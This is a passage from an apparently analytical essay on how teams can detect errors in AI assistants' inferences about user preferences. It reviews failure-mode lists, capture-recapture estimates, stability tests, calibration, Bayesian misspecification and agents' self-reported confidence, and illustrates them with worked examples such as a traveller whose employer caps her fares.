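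The formula assumes that a failure on one team's list is no more likely than any other failure to be on the other team's list. This is false if some failures are hard for everyone to think of. Suppose the insurance assistant has 20 further failures that neither team could have imagined. The teams would still list 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and estimate a total of 30. But the true total would be 50, and 25 failures would be unlisted instead of 5.

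The estimate can be far too low even when every failure has some chance of being found. Suppose two teams each have a 90% chance of finding each of 20 obvious failures and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 subtle ones. On average, each team would list 21 failures, and 16.5 would be on both lists. The formula would give a total of about 27. Since the two lists together would contain 25 or 26, the teams would conclude that they had missed one or two, when they had missed about 24, nearly all of them subtle.

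Teams that build assistants are likely to share blind spots, because they read the same design documents and their members often have similar incomes and lives. Their lists of failure modes may therefore agree closely and still omit failures that affect the same groups of users.

The estimate can also be too high, because two teams with different expertise, such as laboratory work and pharmacy, may produce lists that overlap less than they would by chance. This may have happened in Shebl's study, so the true number could be below 147. For two similar teams, the estimate is better read as a minimum than as a best guess.

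A company could use language models as cheap extra teams, but these may share blind spots too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and human experts described the limitations of research papers on microbes and cancer. The experts tended to mention different limitations, while the models emphasised similar ones. Each model tended to combine points from several experts, so a single model might add a good deal to one expert's list. If models are also this similar when they list failure modes, a second model would add little, and the formula would make two models' lists look more complete than they are.

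### Judging a list by reading it

Many companies will have only one list and a manager who decides whether it is complete enough. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how well people make this judgement in *Fault Trees*. They showed participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked them to estimate the percentage of starting failures that belonged to each branch. Other participants saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added the share of those three branches to "all other problems".

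*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results for students and for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The figures for the full tree come from 93 students and 13 mechanics.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had noticed | "Other" as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
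| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That is a little harsh, but even these experts failed to account for more than half of what was missing.

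In a second study, people who saw a shortened fault tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of failure modes might likewise make an assistant seem safer than it is.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may think mainly of the causes in front of them, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or their answers may depend on how credible they find the story that comes with the tree. If uncertainty about the branches contributes to the effect, the experiment exaggerates how much people forget, because someone who counts a faulty ignition switch as a battery problem hasn't forgotten about it.

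A simple precaution is to have reviewers write their own lists before they see the team's. They are then less likely to follow the team's headings, and the company gets a second list for the capture-recapture estimate.

### Whether a different method helps

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The students wrote software safety requirements, which are closely related to failures but not the same.

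| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of all reported types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in about 23% more time, so the extra time doesn't fully explain its advantage. But these figures compare each method with what the students found using all three, and nobody knows how many requirements the students failed to find with any of them.

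The shares of requirements also add up to exactly 100%. Either no two methods led to the same requirement, which would suggest that many more remained to be found, or Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a shared requirement once for each method, which would make the first column a measure of how much each method produced. Either way, 44.3% is not the share of all existing requirements that STPA finds.

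In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found less difference between the methods. They applied FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance braking system and concluded that the results were similar to those of an earlier STPA of the same system. Sulaman had also led the STPA study, so the two analyses may not have been independent. Neither comparison had a complete list to measure the methods against, and together they are weak evidence that changing the method would fill the gaps.

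Language models can make the work faster. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues tested their software on real analyses by engineers and researchers, and report that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). But a model can complete every task in an analysis correctly and still miss a hazard that the analysis doesn't cover.

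*HARNESS* (2025) describes a system that writes risk reports for hazardous work at US Department of Energy sites. GPT-4 compared 20 of these reports with the corresponding work plans and gave them an average of 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy, but only 3.0 for completeness. The reports covered the major hazards but missed some that were specific to a facility. GPT-4 may have missed hazards too, because it had no expert's list to compare the reports with. A stronger test would have experts and a language model list hazards independently, then match the two lists item by item and check both against what later went wrong.

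### Whether an incomplete list is good enough

Defenders of these procedures can reply that an incomplete list can still be useful. If the hospital teams' lists had helped staff prevent the 13 incidents they covered, the meetings would probably have been worth the time, even though the lists missed nine others.

The reply is strongest when a test checks the result of an inference rather than one cause. Suppose the insurance team knows that the assistant may misread a lack of claims, so it has the assistant show a sample of customers both plans, with premiums and deductibles side by side. The carpenter would probably pick Plus. The test would reveal the wrong recommendation even if it had an unlisted cause, such as his fear that the insurer would see his answers. So the number of unlisted failures matters less than the number that tests and monitoring would miss.

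However, a list can also direct attention to the wrong place. Shebl's two teams would have had the hospital work on two sets of five failures with none in common. A team that tests only the failures it has listed may also stop looking too early, which is a danger if a shortened list makes a system seem safer. The reply therefore holds only if the team also monitors for unlisted errors, for example by regularly asking a random sample of users, including those who never complain, what they would have chosen.

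The hospital studies don't show whether making a list leads to better results than spending the same time another way. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some teams to list failure modes and others to spend the same amount of time testing the assistant however they liked. They could then interview users in depth about what they wanted and count how many of the harmful errors each team's tests caught. If the teams with lists caught more, especially errors that were not on their lists, that would be good evidence for the reply.

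A cheaper version could use simulated users with known preferences and an assistant with planted errors. Researchers would know how many errors they had planted, whereas no one knew the true number of errors in the hospital studies. But someone has to think of an error before planting it, so this version could not measure how well a list protects users from errors nobody has thought of.

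## What stability tests detect and miss

In a stability test, a team changes something that should not affect what a user prefers, such as the wording of a question, and checks whether the inferred preference stays the same. The test doesn't depend on a list of failure modes, which covers only errors that somebody has thought of. The team also doesn't need to know the user's actual preference, so it can test thousands of inferences without asking users.

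The test can be of a person's answers or of a system's inference from them. If the answers change, the person may have no settled preference to infer. If the answers stay the same and the inference changes, the fault is in the system. Tests also differ in what they vary:

- Repetition asks the same question again, minutes or months later.
- Rewording asks it in other words with the same meaning.
- An order test swaps the options around.
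- A related-items test asks several questions whose answers have to fit together.
- Resampling repeats the inference with some of the data left out or drawn again at random.
- A change of model gives the same data to a different AI system.
- A change of assumptions repeats the inference with a different choice model.

The case of the traveller whose employer capped her fares shows how much the choice of test matters. An hour is worth £40 to her, but her assistant inferred £10 from the ten slow bookings she made under the cap. The table shows what happens to that estimate when the team changes one thing at a time.

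| Change | Odds in favour of £10 an hour |
|---|---|
| None | 75 million to 1 |
| Leave out any one booking | 12 million to 1 |
| Draw ten bookings at random, with repeats allowed | 75 million to 1, every time |
| Start with a 1% probability of £10 instead of 50% | 760,000 to 1 |
| Halve β, so that she chooses less reliably | 4,400 to 1 |
| Assume that she could book only the slow flight | 1 to 1 |

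Resampling checks whether a conclusion depends on which bookings happened to be in the data. It can't help here because the cap affected all ten. Changing the assumptions can help, but only if the team changes the right one. Halving β, for example, leaves the assistant almost certain of the wrong answer.

The last row shows that the answer depends on whether she could have booked the fast flight, and the team can ask her that. It doesn't show that her time is worth £40 an hour.

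### Whether a stable inference is a correct one

The argument for trusting stable inferences is that a real preference stays the same when irrelevant details change, whereas mistakes change because they come from those details, such as an odd phrase or an unlucky sample. By this argument, an inference that survives enough variation is probably correct.

Both premises have exceptions, as the off-diagonal cells of this table show.

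| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | An assistant infers that someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years prefers it to coffee | An assistant infers from ten capped bookings that the traveller values an hour at £10 |
| **Unstable** | An assistant infers that a user wants definitions in a report for colleagues, but none in a report for the user's own reading | An assistant infers £10 an hour when the cheap flight comes first in the list, and £90 when the fast one does |

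The second premise does not hold in the traveller's case, because the cause of the mistake never varied. The first does not hold in the report reader's case, where a detail that a tester might consider irrelevant mattered to the user.

A more modest claim is that stability makes an inference more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on how often wrong inferences also pass the test. Suppose 60% of an assistant's inferences are right, and 95% of the right ones stay the same after rewording. If 30% of the wrong ones also stay the same, 83% of the inferences that pass are right, which is a useful improvement over 60%. If 90% of the wrong ones stay the same, only 61% of those that pass are right, so passing the test is almost no evidence that an inference is correct.

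The team can't learn that survival rate from the test itself, because someone has to find out which inferences were wrong.

### When people's own answers change

Developers of language models collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to give answers people would rate highly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether these ratings express preferences. A rating can be a genuine preference, a constructed preference, a non-attitude, or a measurement artifact, as when someone misreads the task.

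One proposal distinguishes types of response by checking whether answers are consistent over time, between equivalent wordings, between orders of presentation, and across different items that involve the same value. For example, answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, while answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the check for stability over time to PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In 44 cases, the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

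The check showed only that the ratings differed. Coders then judged the cause, partly from the kind of content. They classified all 18 cases with greetings and similar content as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the ratings. But a rater who had misunderstood the scale on one occasion could have given the same ratings.

The wording check used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

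These inconsistencies did not average out. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. A rater who gives nearly every request the top score also looks consistent, which may explain part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve the resulting models.

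Ghafouri and colleagues also describe an error that none of their four checks can detect. Suppose the developers ask for "helpful" answers, meaning emotionally supportive ones, but a rater takes the word to mean "informative". The rater can give the same ratings next month, in any order and under any equivalent wording, because they express a genuine preference for informative answers. A model trained on these ratings would give facts to people who wanted comfort. Kops and Tsakas's adviser that overlooks nicotine spray is a similar case, because its recommendations are coherent even though it misreads the menu. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking raters in interviews what they took the word to mean, or comparing how different groups use it.

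### Telling change from noise

A preference can also change between two tests, and then both answers may be right. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by asking members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared twice in every session.

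Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs, such as one patient having more children and the other more years to gain.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well each person's models agreed across sessions. This measures whether someone's way of deciding stayed the same, even if some of their answers changed. For example, a participant might answer close cases differently from one session to the next but still weigh children against years of life in the same way. They split the group at the median on each measure and found that 147 people were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one.

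Instability was a good warning of prediction errors. Neural networks trained on each person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Part of that gap was unavoidable, because a model that gives one answer per pair can't predict both answers of someone who contradicts themselves about that pair.

Stability was less reassuring as a sign that the model would predict someone correctly. A version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together made slightly more errors (3 points) for people who were stable on both measures than for those who were stable on only one. A person can answer consistently and still differ from most people, so a model trained on everyone's answers may consistently get that person wrong.

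Participants who gave stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this, even over many sessions, because they don't include the person's reasons. The study used hypothetical cases and lasted only days, so it provides little evidence about how preferences change over years.

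A user's stated reasons can sometimes explain an apparent inconsistency. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of what users want from AI research assistants, describes a user who first chose to start a report with definitions of fall detection because they suited the audience. The same user later rejected the definitions, explaining that they "already know what a fall is". A repeat test would count this as inconsistent, although the user wanted different things from a report to share and a report to read.

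An inference can also stay the same when it should change. *HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 models long, generated conversation histories in which some of the user's preferences changed. The models failed to infer the changes even when given every relevant conversation. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points in one comparison and 11 in another. Asking such a model the same question ten times would only confirm the outdated preference. A useful repeat test therefore must also collect new evidence from the user.

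### Stable averages and unstable individuals

A stability test can also pass because it is too weak to detect a change. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) revisits Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people often choose a safe bet but put a higher price on a risky one. The paper collects 323 earlier experiments of this general kind, and 424 newer ones in which the same people gave both choices and valuations.

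The usual test compares the share of people who choose the safe bet with the share who value it more highly. Any significant difference counts as evidence against stable preferences. By that standard, a one-sided test rejects stability in 56% of the experiments in each set.

But the two shares can differ even if nobody's preference changes. Suppose everyone prefers the risky bet, and people make random errors 40% of the time when choosing and 10% of the time when pricing. Then 40% will choose the safe bet but only 10% will price it higher, a 30-point difference that comes entirely from the error rates.

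O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore worked out which pairs of shares stable preferences could produce. Both shares should be on the same side of one half if errors are equally likely in either direction and unrelated to preferences, and if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. They could reject this prediction in only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones.

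If the only assumption is that each person's errors are symmetric, the shares can differ by up to 50 points. The shares in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment differed by about 39 points, so they would pass this test. Lichtenstein and Slovic had more information, because they knew which pair of answers each student gave, but they also assumed that everyone had the same error rates.

Linking each person's choices to their valuations gave a very different result. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted the newer experiments into 84 groups and assumed that preferences and errors followed bell-shaped distributions. They now rejected stable average preferences in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the estimation method. The direction was inconsistent, with people more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the rest.

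This doesn't prove that preferences were unstable in four fifths of the groups. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that each test checks stability together with assumptions about errors, and either could be false. The valuations were lopsided, with a median $2.77 above the mean, so the assumption of a bell-shaped distribution is doubtful.

The same weakness can affect tests of an assistant. Suppose a team finds that its assistant infers a preference for morning flights for 60 of 100 users, and for 60 again after the team rewords their messages. The totals match, but the assistant could have changed its inference for as many as 80 users, 40 in each direction, so the team has to compare the results user by user. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) gives a similar warning about using language models to classify users' states. Combining many classifications made the measures more stable,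 but that doesn't justify basing decisions on a single classification.

### Whether surviving inferences are more accurate

In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested whether a language model that describes a person the same way every time usually describes that person accurately. They studied personality traits, which are not preferences but raise the same problem. They gave three language models transcripts of interviews about people's recent experiences and compared the models' ratings with each person's own answers to a ten-item questionnaire.

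In three repeated runs of one model, agreement on the five main traits ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. But no correlation between a model's ratings and people's own answers exceeded 0.27. For the item "is outgoing, sociable", agreement across the repeated runs was 0.93, while the correlation with people's answers was slightly negative for all three models. Rerunning one model or switching to another would not have revealed that error.

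The models are old, and a ten-item questionnaire is a rough measure of personality. Results also seem to depend on the evidence a model receives. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) used guided conversations designed to assess personality and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with a longer questionnaire, although with only 33 participants. So repeatable inferences can be reasonably accurate, but repeatability doesn't show that they are.

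*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every one of a set of random samples. The paper's own tests used 15 samples. Raising the number to 100 might catch a few more errors, but it would not catch an error that the model makes every time.

Rewording tests have a different weakness, because an assistant can pass them by ignoring the user. *CURP* (2026) introduces a personalisation method and tests it by having a language model reword the histories of 100 users without changing their meaning. The method produced more consistent results than competing methods. Consistency is desirable, but an assistant that never used the histories would have scored perfectly. A team should therefore also make a change that ought to matter, such as replacing one user's history with another's, and check that the result changes.

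Poor performance can also persist when a prompt is reworded. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked language models to predict whether users would be satisfied with a research assistant's work. The predictions were unreliable whether the prompt included six worked examples, three, or none, and they were still unreliable when the question was simplified.

Rewording may also be too small a change to reveal instability. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured models' own apparent preferences, not users', and found a significant shift in 10% of comparisons when the wording changed and in 37% when the deployment setting changed. If inferences about users behave similarly, an assistant could pass every rewording test in the laboratory and still give different advice when deployed on a travel site.

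The most direct evidence on whether consistency predicts accuracy comes from medicine. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts, and how prone they were to a set of known mistakes. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more prone to the mistakes, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be. A company that picked the most consistent model could therefore end up with a worse one, though nobody seems to have checked whether the finding holds for inferences about preferences.

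Related-items tests are more informative, because a failure can prove that something is wrong without anyone asking the user. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked for dollar judgements about flights, flats and hotels. They asked both how much the person would pay for one item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

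For example, suppose a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to £240 for the slow flight and £320 for the fast one. At fares of £100 and £200, the slow flight leaves her £140 better off and the fast one £120, so the fast fare would have to fall by £20 to make the two equally attractive. If the model instead estimates that the fast fare would have to rise by £30 to make them equal, that estimate ranks the fast flight first, while the earlier ones rank the slow flight first. If each flight is worth a fixed sum to her, at least one of these estimates must be wrong.

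Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies in all three domains, particularly between the two ways of asking. Averaging repeated answers would not remove them, because the averages differed too. A system that infers a user's preferences from such judgements could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which question its designers chose.

Passing the test would prove much less. A model that always valued the traveller's time at £10 an hour would pass even if that rate were wrong for the traveller, because it would put the fast flight's advantage at £50 in both kinds of question. Ford and colleagues say that their test measures coherence, not accuracy for the person.

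Asking users the same questions again also shows how much a system could have predicted. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) used a survey that asked people the same questions about four weeks apart. It looked at how each person's answers differed from the average answer to each question, and estimated that 61.2% of that variation was stable and the rest was noise. People's earlier answers recovered 58% of the stable part, while a language model given detailed descriptions of them recovered about 10%. The model's failures were therefore mostly not due to people answering inconsistently.

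Comparing a model's score with users' own consistency can mislead if the comparison uses only averages. In *DRACULA*, users' new selections predicted their original ones with an F1 score of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 on the same selections. But the scores for individual users ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, and GPT-5 failed to capture the preferences of some of the most stable users, so the similar averages don't show that it had reached the limit of what anyone could predict.

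None of these studies both checks which of a system's inferences about users stay the same after rewording and asks the users which inferences are right. A company with a few hundred willing users could do this in a week or two and measure how often wrong inferences stay the same. Until then, a team has good reason to investigate an inference that changes, but little reason to trust one just because it doesn't.

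### Which failures each test can reveal

The table assumes that the team runs each test on its own and compares results for individual users.

| Test | Can reveal | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Random answers, and preferences that have changed if the user supplies new evidence | A word that the user or the system misreads in the same way every time |
| Rewording | Preferences that depend on how someone asked, and inferences that depend on particular phrases | A false assumption that applies under every wording, or an assistant that ignores the user |
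| Order | Careless answers, and a habit of favouring whichever option comes first | An option that is missing from every list |
| Related items | Judgements that no single ranking could produce | A coherent ranking that is false, or that belongs to someone else in the household |
| Resampling | A conclusion that depends on a few unusual observations | A cause that affected all the data, such as the employer's cap |
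| Change of model | A peculiarity of one model | An error that both models make |
| Change of assumptions | A conclusion that depends on an assumption the team has varied | An assumption that nobody thought to vary |

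## What stated uncertainty detects and misses

An assistant can attach a probability, a range or a statement of doubt to what it infers about a user. If these expressions of uncertainty were reliable, they would catch many of the errors that stability tests miss. An inference can stay the same under every rewording and still be wrong, but it would do little harm if the assistant added that it was only 55% sure, because the user would know to check it.

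### Doubt within a choice model and doubt about it

After the traveller made ten slow bookings under a fare cap that her assistant had no information about, the assistant stated odds of 75 million to 1 that she values an hour at £10 rather than £40. Those odds assume that she chose freely from the flights on the list, that she chooses as the Boltzmann model describes, and that she values an hour at either £10 or £40. They express only the uncertainty that would remain if all three assumptions were true.

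Bayes' rule can't produce doubt about the choice model's assumptions, because it only divides probability among the possibilities that the designers included. An assistant that reports odds of 75 million to 1 that a stranger's employer has no travel policy is in effect making a bet that few people would make.

This limits how well calibrated such an assistant can be. A system is calibrated if its inferences are right as often as its stated probabilities imply, so about nine in ten of those it makes with 90% confidence are right. If even one traveller in a thousand has a cap, inferences made at odds of 75 million to 1 will be wrong far more often than those odds imply.

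### Why more data can strengthen a wrong answer

When a choice model is misspecified, more data usually makes a Bayesian system surer of whichever wrong answer fits best. The measure of fit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P₀(x) is the real probability that a person does x, and P_θ(x) is the probability according to a candidate set of preferences θ, then

KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ) = Σ P₀(x) × log(P₀(x) / P_θ(x))

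and the system settles on the candidate with the smallest divergence:

θ* = argmin KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ)

Under the cap, the traveller always takes the slow flight. The £10 hypothesis gives this a probability of 0.73, so its divergence is log(1/0.73), or 0.31. The £40 hypothesis gives it 0.12, for a divergence of 2.13. Both hypotheses are wrong about how she books, but the divergence for £10 is smaller by 1.81. Each booking therefore multiplies the odds in favour of £10 by e^1.81, or 6.1, the factor that produced the 75 million.

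This can happen even when her behaviour is less uniform. If the cap applies to a random half of her trips and an hour is worth £40 to her, she takes the slow flight 56% of the time. The divergence is 0.07 for £10 and 0.56 for £40, so the odds in favour of £10 over £40 will typically be about 140 to 1 after ten bookings and more than a billion trillion to 1 after a hundred.

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this result, in which the posterior concentrates, under some conditions, near the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) requires that no candidate rule out anything that can really happen. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior is not enough. These complications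 hardly matter for a list of two candidates, like the assistant's.

An assistant that reports a range has the same problem. Suppose it considers every possible value of an hour and starts with no strong view. With the cap on half her trips, it will settle on about £17.60, because a traveller with that value would take the slow flight 56% of the time. Its 95% range will be roughly £14 to £22 after 100 bookings and £16 to £19 after 1,000, both far below the true value of £40.

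The Bernstein-von Mises theorem describes the narrowing bell curve behind such ranges. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proves versions that also cover misspecified models, provided that the log-likelihood is concave, as it is for the Boltzmann model when the only unknown is the value of an hour. Under misspecification, the width of the curve can be wrong too. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review, explains that the posterior's spread no longer matches the smallest error possible for an unbiased estimate, and discusses ways to improve on the standard posterior. Even with a better width, a range centred on £17.60 has to be very wide to include £40.

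### A list of candidates without the true one

Some systems avoid probabilities and keep every preference that is compatible with the person's answers. They choose an action that is acceptable under all of these preferences. This is more cautious as long as the person's true preference is among them.

Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, show how one honest answer can remove it. In their example, a person's choices follow cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The person chooses between £10,000 for certain and a bet with a 40% chance of winning £250,000 and a 60% chance of losing £150,000.

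This person values £10 at 0.0192, winning £250 at 0.2162, and losing £150 at −0.1208. With the true probabilities, the bet is worth 0.4 × 0.2162 − 0.6 × 0.1208, or 0.0140, less than the certain £10. But the person treats the 40% chance as about 44% and the 60% chance as about 59%, so the bet seems worth 0.0238 and the person takes it.

Now suppose the system assumes expected utility theory, in which people use the true probabilities. When it learns that the person took the bet, it rules out every set of values that would make the bet worth less than £10. This rules out the person's true values, and no later answer can bring them back. Zhang and colleagues construct similar examples for two other simplified theories.

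They also simulated a longer series of questions with the same mistaken assumption. After 40 or more questions, the true value function lay outside the range of candidates. The aim was to calculate how much cash would make a risky position acceptable to the person, and the mistaken model put the amount too high. This error was cautious, but it came from one simulated person and might not be cautious for another.

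If the answers contradict every candidate, a list of this kind becomes empty, and the designers know something is wrong. However, people also make slips, so designers often allow for some mistaken answers. Zhang and colleagues describe one version that lets a fixed share of the answers be wrong. This helps if the person misread one question in ten. It wouldn't help the traveller, whose ten bookings all mislead in the same direction, and it makes an empty list less likely when the model is wrong.

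### Several models that share an error

A team can also run several models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. For the traveller, it could run several assistants that each assume a different β. Their confidence would differ, but they would all recommend the slow flight, because they all assume that she could have booked the other one.

The same approach is common with language models. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues' work on semantic uncertainty looked for disagreement in meaning among repeated answers from a single model. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, use several different models instead, to produce training data for an assistant that has to learn when to ask a clarifying question. Each model answers the same request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If p is the share of answers in a group, the disagreement is the entropy:

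E = −Σ p × log(p)

Yang and colleagues treat a request as unclear if the entropy, E, is at least 0.45. With five models, for example, one dissenting answer gives an entropy of 0.50, which is high enough to trigger a question. If all five agree, the entropy is zero.

However, different models can share a tendency. The four models in Hosseini and colleagues' study usually filled gaps in a person's ranking with the same rule, so an ensemble of them would show little or no disagreement about how to fill a gap, even though the ranking didn't determine the answer.

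Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree even when essential information is missing. They therefore add one model that reads the request itself and judges whether it is complete, and another that resolves any conflict between that judgement and the entropy. This is sensible, but a request such as "book my usual kind of flight" looks complete to any reader, so the extra models would have no reason to suspect the cap.

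The way the system chooses questions has a related weakness. To compare possible questions, it simulates a user's answer to each one, has all the models respond again, and picks the question that reduces the entropy most. A question therefore scores well if it brings the models into agreement, even if they agree on something false, so "Do you usually take the slow flight?" would score very well.

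### What agents report about their own confidence

Developers who use a commercial language model often can't inspect its internal probabilities or afford to run it many times, so the practical option is to ask it how confident it is. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested this on agents that shop in a simulated store, do household tasks in a text-based world, or use copies of real websites. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its action from 0 to 1 and explained the rating.

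The agents were overconfident. For GPT-5.1, the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three prompting methods and five sets of tasks. An agent that reported 90% confidence and succeeded 40% of the time would have an error of 0.5. Matsnev suspects that agents tend to justify an action they have just committed to. GPT-5.1 and the four other models in the study are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

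Stated confidence can be useless as a probability and still be useful for ranking cases. When GPT-5.1 was given the simplest prompt and its final confidence was compared across pairs of one success and one failure, the success had the higher confidence in 86% of pairs on the shopping tasks and 85% on the household tasks. Guessing would give 50%. A company could use such a ranking to decide which purchases a person should check first. But on the website tasks the figure was 42%, slightly worse than guessing.

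A method can also rank successes above failures for reasons that have little to do with confidence. One method multiplies an agent's confidence at every step and adjusts for the number of steps. On the household tasks, it separated successes from failures very well, but so did the same calculation with random numbers in place of the agent's confidence, which scored 0.92 to 0.94. This happened because failed attempts were longer, and the calculation gives longer attempts lower values. Counting the steps worked even better.

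Low confidence can mean that a task is difficult or that the request leaves out a needed detail, and only a missing detail calls for a question to the user. Matsnev therefore had agents report a separate "request uncertainty" and ask for clarification when it reached 0.5. To test this, he removed details from half of the tasks, such as the colour and material in a shopping request. An agent that then buys without asking has to guess what the shopper prefers.

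The separate number improved the agents' decisions about when to ask. On the household tasks, the F1 score for these decisions, averaged over the five models, was 73% higher than with the simplest prompt. But GPT-5.1 still asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Since half of the requests are incomplete, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 scored higher than that, with 0.76.

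Extra reporting also seemed to distract the agents. Their average success across all tasks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% when they also had to report request uncertainty. The difference is small but consistent with Matsnev's reading of the transcripts.

For preference misinference, the more serious limit is that the number reflects only whether the agent thinks the request leaves something open. An assistant with ten slow bookings on file could reasonably report that nothing is open, since it believes it already knows what the traveller wants.

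### Checks, catch-alls and wider models

A predictive check compares what a person did with what the favoured hypothesis predicted. It can give reason to doubt the choice model because it tests whether even the best hypothesis on the list predicts the person's behaviour well, rather than just ranking the hypotheses against each other.

If the traveller values an hour at £10 and chooses freely, she should take the slow flight about 73% of the time. The chance that she takes it ten times out of ten is 0.73 to the power of 10, or about 4%, but such a run is a weak warning. Suppose 990 travellers with this value choose freely and 10 others have a cap. The check would flag all 10 capped travellers and about 43 of the rest, so only about one in five flagged travellers would have a cap.

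The warning grows stronger with more data, while the posterior only becomes more confident. Twenty slow bookings out of twenty would have a 0.2% chance. But the warning disappears if the assistant can also adjust β. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.02, a traveller who values an hour at £10 would have a 94% chance of taking the slow flight ten times out of ten. The assistant would conclude that she is unusually consistent, but the better fit would not make that explanation any truer.

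Some wrong explanations fit perfectly from the start. When the cap applied to half her trips, a value of £17.60 predicted her bookings exactly, so checking how often she took the slow flight could not reveal the error. The same is true of the case where the overnight flight saved her a hotel room.

Checks on different situations are more powerful. Suppose another route has a slow flight for £100 and a fast one for £140, again saving five hours. Both are under the cap, so the traveller, who values an hour at £40, takes the fast flight nearly every time. Someone who values an hour at £10 would take it only 55% of the time, so the chance of them taking it ten times in a row is 0.3%. A check on this route alone would give a clear warning. Ordinary updating would be much slower, because each fast booking multiplies the odds in favour of £40 by only 1.75. Starting from 75 million to 1 against,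 the assistant would need about 32 such bookings to reach even odds.

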